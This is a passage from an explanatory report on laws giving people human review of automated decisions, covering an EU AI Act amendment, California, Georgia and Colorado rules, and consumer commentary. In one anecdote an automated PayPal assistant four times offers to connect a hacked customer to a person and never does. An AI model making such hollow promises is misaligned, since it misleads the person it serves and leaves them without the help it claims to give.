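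The same amendment weakened a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that governance specialists think oversight works only if reviewers have enough knowledge, training and authority to recognise when something is wrong. But the amendment also allows more organisations to use sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. That could help a lender that wants to test its refusals for racial bias but has had no legal basis for using data on ethnicity.

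### US state rules and the right to reach a person

American rules vary by state and by type of decision. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), a consumer advocate's commentary, describes several. Since 2025, California has barred health plans from denying care on the basis of an algorithm alone, and a licensed human provider must make the decision. From 2027, insurers in Georgia may not issue a denial until a person has reviewed and approved it.

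Georgia's rule has the form of an internal check, because it covers every denial and applies before the patient learns of it. Its effect will depend on what counts as a review, which Cigna and its patients are also disputing.

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027 and covers a wider range of consequential decisions. People who receive an unfavourable decision can request review by a trained person with the power to overturn it. As with the later stage of Article 22, this review happens only after the decision and only if the person requests it.

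From 2027, California's new privacy rules will require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions to let consumers opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Elliott calls this exception a loophole. It may still suit many consumers, since an appeal is more useful than an opt-out to somebody who has already been refused, but they lose the chance to avoid the software before it makes a mistake.

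All of these laws depend on how serious the decision is. When hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125, an automated assistant offered four times to connect her to a person. She accepted each time, but it never connected her. Elliott argues that these laws gave her no right to a human, because losing $125 to a hacker is not a "consequential decision" about credit, housing, work, insurance or health care. In August 2024 the White House had promised that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the bureau never proposed one.
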